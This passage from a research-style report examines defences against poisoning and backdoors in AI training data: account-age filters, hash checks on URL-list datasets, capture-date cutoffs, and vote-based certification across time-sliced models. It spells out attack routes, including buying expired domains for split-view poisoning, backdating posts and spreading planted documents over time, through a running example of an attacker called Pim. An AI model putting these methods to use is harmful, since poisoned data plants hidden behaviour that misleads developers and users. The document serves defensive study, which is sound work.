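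Researchers who study Reddit already exclude accounts by their behaviour, though for other reasons. *Adolescence to Adulthood Online* (2026) describes dropping 281 accounts that had made 15 or more posts within a minute, then another 2,554 whose posts were more than 90% similar to other posts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* describes keeping only users who averaged at most 24 comments a day, which it calls "highly effective" at excluding bots.

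These limits suit studies that need mostly human authors, but they would be too loose against poisoning. At 24 posts a day, one account could make 384 in the 16-day window above, more than the 250 documents in the main backdoor experiments. A useful cap would have to be much lower and apply to each account's total across the whole dataset. That would discard a lot of good text, since a few dedicated people often write a large part of a site. The builder could allow more posts from accounts with a long record, but attackers could then buy such accounts to get the higher limit.

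### Whether anyone has tested an account-age filter

No published study appears to have tested whether applying an account-age filter to a poisoned corpus stops models trained on it from learning the backdoor. The case for the filter rests on the arithmetic above and on evidence from related subjects, such as Wikipedia's trial of a four-day rule.

Most published advice doesn't recommend filtering by account age. Graf and colleagues recommend that websites require accounts and limit how fast people can post, but they don't propose a minimum account age. The remedies on vgel.me, which range from having several different models vote on each text to writing new datasets by hand, don't include one either. RAND's *Data Provenance* recommends trust filters in general terms.

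Older work on provenance, the record of where data came from, addresses a different weakness. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) relies on authentication, which can show who supplied a file and whether anyone has altered it since. It can't detect poisoned files that a dishonest supplier signs with their real name.

A direct test would take fairly little compute at the scale of the smaller pretraining experiments. Researchers could take a source with registration dates, insert the same poisoned documents under accounts of various ages, and train one model for each minimum age. They would also need to train models on data with the same amount of text removed at random, to separate the effect of the age rule from the effect of having less data.

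The result of testing an account-age filter would depend heavily on the ages researchers gave the attacker's accounts. The filter would look perfect if all the accounts were new, because it would remove everything they posted, and useless if all were old. Researchers would learn more by giving the attacker a budget and letting them choose between waiting for new accounts to age and buying old ones, using prices for accounts on the sites being tested.

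Records of past spam could show which account ages are realistic, but the usual archives are a biased source. Moderators have already deleted most of the spam they noticed, and deleted posts may be missing from the dumps. The spam that remains comes disproportionately from accounts that escaped notice. The platforms may still have the deleted posts and the registration dates of the accounts that posted them, so they are best placed to work out how much planted text a given minimum age would have stopped.

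## Dated snapshots, content hashes and cutoff dates

An account-age filter works on a stored copy of a site, but the makers of many datasets publish only a list of web addresses, often with a caption or label for each. Every user then downloads the content separately. Carlini and colleagues give storage costs, privacy and copyright as the reasons. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion images with captions, and the images would fill several hundred terabytes.

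A list of web addresses doesn't preserve their content as a snapshot does, because whoever controls an address can change what it serves. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes the content after the dataset's makers list the address but before others download from it.

Suppose the bicycle forum Pim uses closes and its owner lets the domain name expire. Pim can buy the name and serve his soup recipe at the address of every old thread. If a dataset maker listed those addresses years ago, when the threads were about brake cables, anyone who downloads the pages now gets the recipe instead. Pim doesn't have to predict when people will download them, because he can leave the recipe up for as long as he owns the domain. No moderators remain to delete it, and he can put any join date or posting date on the pages.

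### Buying expired domains

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten image datasets to find out how many listed addresses an attacker could take over. They ran the lookups from two data centres in May and August 2022, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed to find it. They then checked whether a registrar was offering it for sale. The table shows five of the datasets.

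| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | At least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | At least 0.01% |

Older lists tend to contain more expired domains, but new lists aren't safe either. COYO-700M came out while the researchers were writing their paper. On the day of its release, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of 0.1% of its images. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, which gave some of the domains they collected first time to lapse.

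At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000).

The attack affects only people who download the content after the attacker buys the domains. To see whether people were still downloading the datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each one, logged the requests, and answered each request with a "not found" error. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains, and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for that dataset's images. By this strict count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

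The researchers then swapped images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, on the result. An attacker who buys a domain can't change the captions in the published list, so the researchers replaced images whose captions already suited the attack. Each attack altered 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The attacks made the model misclassify six of ten target pictures and made a safety filter flag nine of ten other pictures that were harmless.

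Neither result is a backdoor in a language model. But an attacker would probably have more freedom with a list of text pages than with a list of captioned images, because he could write the whole document himself.

Carlini and colleagues also searched for real attacks by looking for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. In Conceptual Captions 3M, the only match on image similarity was a domain that belonged to a speculator and showed advertisements. LAION-400M was harder to check because about 4.2 million of its domains had at least one modified image by August 2022. They examined a few thousand of these, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. A large, crude attack before that date is therefore unlikely, but a small one could be among the domains they didn't examine.

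### Checking downloads against a hash

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing one bit of the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If a dataset's makers publish a hash beside each address, the download program can hash each file it receives and discard any that don't match. Pim's recipe would fail this check because the makers computed the hash from a thread about brake cables.

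The check also discards a lot of harmless content. Carlini and colleagues compared the original images from the first download of Conceptual Captions 3M in 2018 with a new download in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for ordinary reasons, such as a website resizing or recompressing its pictures.

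Web pages would probably fail hash checks even more often, since many contain advertisements or visitor counts that change constantly. Hashing only the main text would help, but a single new comment could still cause a mismatch. COYO-700M instead comes with perceptual hashes, which are meant to stay the same after small changes to an image. Checks that use them discard less data, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that produces the expected hash.

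After Carlini and colleagues contacted the makers of the datasets, six datasets gained SHA-256 cryptographic hashes. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. LAION-400M's makers kept the check optional because, according to Carlini and colleagues, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

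Reviewers of Carlini and colleagues' paper objected that split-view poisoning works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset from the past decade lacked these checks, and that three more datasets without them had appeared since the paper's first version. The objection is fair as a comment on novelty, but attackers can still exploit a known weakness.

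A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash. If Pim's posts were on the forum page at that moment, the check will accept the poisoned page and reject the page after moderators remove them. If a dataset's makers list addresses in January but compute the hashes from a fresh download in December, the hash for a domain that changed owners in between will match its new content.

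Developers who train on Common Crawl's stored pages avoid split-view poisoning because everyone downloads the same copies. But Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody has reviewed those pages, so developers have no trusted version to compare them with.

### What a cutoff date keeps out

A corpus that contains only pages captured by 1 March can't include Pim's posts of 9 March, however old his accounts were, but it may include anything he planted in February.

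How well a cutoff works depends partly on when attackers can learn of it. If a developer decides in October 2026 to use only pages captured before 2022, new attackers are too late to plant anything in them. Announcing a cutoff six months ahead gives attackers a deadline to work towards, as Wikimedia's published dump dates do.

Another advantage of an old snapshot is that moderators have had years since the capture to remove bad text from the live site. Developers seem to make little use of this. They could compare the snapshot with the current site and drop whatever has disappeared, which amounts to holding the text for years before accepting it. This would also drop honest posts that users deleted themselves and every page of sites that have closed.

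The main drawback of an early cutoff is the loss of current knowledge, which affects some subjects far more than others. Wang and Feizi trained a program to sort HuffPost news headlines into categories. When they trained it on the latest twelve months of headlines instead of the latest month, its accuracy fell from 59% to 26% on world news but rose from 52% to 62% on travel.

Some of the fall may come from HuffPost changing its categories, since it used most of them for only part of the period. Still, the difference suggests that using one cutoff date for a whole corpus is wasteful. A developer could take text on bicycle repair from an old snapshot and use recent text for subjects that change quickly, ideally from sources with active moderators.

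### Which dates to trust

A cutoff fails if new text carries an old date. This can happen with several of the dates that a dataset builder might use.

| Date | Who sets it | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date printed on a web page | The site's owner | The owner can print any date |
| Date of a forum post | The forum's server | It may stay the same when the user edits the text |
| Date of a code change | The programmer's computer | The programmer can set it to any date |
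| Capture time | The archive | The text may be much older |

The capture time is the safest of these because it can only make text look newer than it is. If an independent archive stored a page on 20 March, the text in that copy existed by then, and Pim can't add a sentence to it in April unless he can alter the archive. A cutoff based on capture time will exclude some old, honest pages that the crawler reached late, but it won't let in text written after the cutoff.

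The developer also has to take the text from the stored copy. Downloading a page today because a search engine dates it to 2021 gives no such protection. Researchers have found this in forecasting tests, where a model is meant to predict an event using only pages from before it happened. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports an audit of the date filters in two search engines.

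| Search engine | Questions tested | At least one page had major later information | At least one page gave the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 393 | 71% | 41% |
| DuckDuckGo | 389 | 81% | 55% |

The causes of the leaks included updates to old pages, boxes linking to newer articles and unreliable date records. Leaks were most common for cutoffs in 2021 and 2022, probably because those pages had had the most time to change. Nobody had planted this information, but a comment that Pim added to a page from 2021 would get past the same filters. The audit recommends using frozen, time-stamped copies of the web.

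Another approach is to read each page and reject any that mention events after the cutoff. In *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasts, only 137 of 10,000 search results that passed such a filter stated a fact from after the cutoff. A language model labelled the results, and human reviewers confirmed all 137 cases and found no leaks in 1,000 of the others, so the filter seems to work well for forecasting. It wouldn't help against Pim, because a leek soup recipe doesn't mention any events.

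FineWeb-Edu, a widely used open corpus of educational pages selected from FineWeb, gives a crawl timestamp for each document. Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) used these timestamps in *TiMoE* to divide a 100-billion-token sample into two-year slices from 2013 to 2024. They warn that the timestamp often differs from the date of writing, so a slice can contain much older text.

Removing duplicates can make these dates less useful. Deduplication for Dolma 3 kept the most recently crawled copy of each page. If a page has not changed since 2016 but the remaining copy dates from 2024, a 2020 cutoff removes the page entirely. A developer should apply the cutoff before removing duplicates, while the 2016 copy is still in the data.

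### Earliness and duration

Wang and Feizi's two measures of an attack can be written as formulas. Let *t*_first and *t*_last be the earliest and latest birth dates among the poisoned examples, and *t*_end the end of data collection. Then

earliness = *t*_end − *t*_first + 1

duration = *t*_last − *t*_first + 1

Honest examples that the attacker kept out, for instance by getting someone's post blocked, also count as poisoned. An attack has the same duration whether the attacker plants one document or ten thousand in a single day.

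A model is robust to an earliness of *τ* for a given input if no attack with that earliness or less can change its answer. Robustness to duration is defined the same way but is harder to achieve, because an attack of limited duration could have happened at any time in the past, while an attack of limited earliness must be recent.

These controls assume that an attacker can't backdate a poisoned example, but web pages, forum posts and code changes can sometimes be backdated. Even where backdating is impossible, an attacker can give honest text a newer date by blocking it and posting it himself later.

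Capture times satisfy the assumption but can overstate how long a contributor was active. Suppose Pim leaves his recipe on an abandoned blog in 2016, and a crawler copies the page every year until 2024. If each copy counts as a new example, Pim appears to have been active for eight years, though he did the work in one afternoon. Dating the text by its first capture would fix this, as long as the software recognises the later copies as the same text.

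### Models that vote by period

Wang and Feizi propose a defence called temporal aggregation. At the end of each period, such as a month, the developer trains a new model on the last *n* periods of data, and the *k* newest models vote on every answer. The developer never retrains older models, so a post from September can't affect a model finished in June.

Suppose a forum uses nine such models, each trained on one month of data, to sort posts into "bicycles" and "cooking". A new post contains the phrase "marmalade lighthouse", and the models vote as follows.

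| Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bicycles | Bicycles | Bicycles | Cooking | Bicycles | Bicycles | Bicycles | Bicycles | Cooking |

"Bicycles" wins by 7 to 2. An attack that started in August could have affected only the last two models. The other seven voted 6 to 1 for "bicycles", so if the last two both voted for "cooking", the result would be 6 to 3. An attack starting in July could narrow the result to 5 to 4, and one starting in June could change the answer by making it 4 to 5. The answer is therefore safe against attacks with an earliness of up to three months.

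In general, the winning label is safe against an earliness of *τ* periods if, for every rival label,

votes for the winner from older models ≥ votes for the rival from older models + *τ*

where the older models are those that the developer trained before the last *τ* periods. If the rule for breaking ties favours the rival, the winner needs one more vote.

For duration, the defender has to consider every run of consecutive months, since the attack could have ended long ago. Any two-month attack flips at most two "bicycles" votes, which leaves "bicycles" ahead 5 to 4. A three-month attack from January to March could flip three votes and change the answer, so the answer is safe only against attacks lasting up to two months.

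Training each model on more months makes this worse, because each month's data then goes into more models. If each model trains on *n* months, an attack lasting *τ* months can reach up to *τ* + *n* − 1 models. If the nine models had each trained on three months and voted the same way, even a one-month attack could have changed the answer.

Unusually, the guarantee holds for any number of planted documents. Whether Pim posts 250 or 250 million documents in August, he controls only one of the nine votes. The proof allows for the worst case, where a single poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of every model trained on it.

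But an attacker could, in theory, defeat the defence by spreading the same documents over time. Three documents, one in each of the first three months, would be enough to change the answer above if each one controlled a model. Real backdoors need far more than one document per model, so the protection should be better in practice, but the proof can't assume that.

The guarantee means only that the answer is the same as it would have been without the attack, and that answer could still be wrong. It also applies to one input at a time. Large majorities on ordinary posts don't show what would happen with a post that contains the trigger, so the developer has to count the votes on each new input.

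### Results on news headlines

Wang and Feizi tested temporal aggregation on 191,939 HuffPost headlines from February 2012 to December 2017, in 41 categories. To simulate a developer who updates the system monthly, they classified each month's headlines with models trained only on earlier months. They used the first 36 months only for training and tested on the remaining 91,329 headlines.

The best single model, trained on only the latest month, got 54.1% of headlines right. A vote among 24 one-month models was only slightly less accurate. For what Wang and Feizi call a sizable share of the headlines, the correct answer was provably safe against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Adding more models greatly improved the protection and reduced accuracy only mildly.

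The researchers calculated the protection from the vote margins, without poisoning any headlines. The results therefore show what the proof guarantees on realistic data, but not how the system would perform against an actual attack, which might do much less damage than the worst case.

All the models also shared one existing language model, RoBERTa, which turned each headline into a list of numbers. Wang and Feizi trained only a small final layer separately for each month. Voting therefore took little computation, because RoBERTa had to process each headline only once. But the guarantee doesn't cover RoBERTa's own training text, and poison there could affect all 24 votes at once.

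### Whether it could protect pretraining

To protect a language model's pretraining in this way, a developer would have to pretrain each voting model separately. According to *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), voting defences may require a developer to train and store thousands of models, run all of them for each prediction, and find thousands of times as much data as one model needs.

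If the periods don't overlap, though, splitting the data doesn't necessarily increase the amount of training. Faro and colleagues pretrained six 480-million-parameter models from scratch, one on each two-year slice of their 100 billion tokens. Together the six processed about as many tokens as one model of the same size trained on all the data, but they scored lower on eight standard tests.

| Model | Average accuracy |
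| --- | --- |
| One model trained on all the data | 52.5% |
| Average of the six separate models | 47.8% |
| Best separate model on each test | 49.5% |
| Six models combined with equal weights | 49.3% |
| Six models combined with learned weights | 49.6% |

The main drawback is therefore lower quality, along with the expense of running six models instead of one. More periods would worsen both. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens suits a model of 500 billion parameters. If a developer divides it equally into 24 periods, each part suits a model of only about 21 billion. A vote among 24 such models is unlikely to match the single large model.

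Faro and colleagues built their system to stop a model from using knowledge from after a given date, and they didn't test it against poison. The system averages the models' probabilities, which would offer no guarantee against poison because one model can decide the answer. For example, a poisoned model might give "leek" a 90% probability of being the next word and "chain" 1%, while each of the other five models gives "leek" 1% and "chain", its most likely word, 12%. "Leek" would then win with an average of about 16%, against 10% for "chain". In a plain vote, "chain" would win by 5 to 1.

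Learning the weights adds another weakness. The component that sets them trains on text from every period, so poisoned text could train it to give more weight to the poisoned model.

### Guarantees for generated text

Voting on whole sentences is harder than voting on categories because two models rarely write the same sentence. Each word also depends on the words before it, so one changed word can alter the rest. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, have the models vote on one token at a time, with every model continuing from the winning token. They also consider voting on short phrases, which is faster but can split the vote among slightly different wordings.

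A defense can guarantee *stability*, meaning that an attacker can't change any part of the generated text, or only *validity*, meaning that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Validity is easier to guarantee and is often what a user cares about.

In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker took 50,000 examples of an AI agent choosing among 150 software tools. They divided these into 500 groups and fine-tuned a separate copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. In the median case, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples to make the agent choose another tool. The agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% before fine-tuning. But running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, versus 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

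Guarantees for free text were much shorter. With 20 models trained on people's preferences between chatbot answers, the basic voting method guaranteed about the first six tokens of an answer against one poisoned example, and less than one token on average against nine. A more elaborate voting method did somewhat better.

Actual attacks did much less damage than these limits allow. With 10% of the preference data poisoned, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model and at most 5.7% of the time against the 20 voting models.

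Ghitu and Wicker didn't divide their data by date, so their guarantee limits the number of poisoned examples. Their figure of 249 is close to the 250 documents in the pretraining experiments, but an attacker who can plant 250 can usually plant more. Dividing by date protects against someone who posts a lot in a short time, while dividing at random protects against someone who posts a little over a long time. Neither method helps much against someone who posts a lot over a long time.

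Ghitu and Wicker's guarantee also covers only post-training data. Every copy started from the same pretrained model, so poisoned web text could already have affected all of them. They list triggered backdoors among the open problems.

Developers may eventually need fewer models for a given level of protection. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) reports that defenders can get stronger guarantees from a small number of models by examining the inside of each one instead of assuming that one bad example controls it. But the paper covers classifiers and attackers who change only the labels on existing examples, not attackers who plant new documents.

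No published work up to 2026 appears to have pretrained language models on data from separate periods and tested whether a vote among them stops a backdoor. Faro and colleagues' models would be a reasonable place to start. Training all six would take less computation than one of the 2-billion-parameter runs in the 250-document study.

Even if the vote worked, it would suppress the new facts that developers want from recent data. Suppose a bicycle maker changes its name in 2024. Only the model trained on the latest slice has the new name in its data, so the other five outvote it and the system gives the old name. The voting rule can't distinguish a true fact that first appeared last year from a lie that someone planted last year. The developer could let the newest model answer alone on recent subjects, but attackers would then target those subjects.
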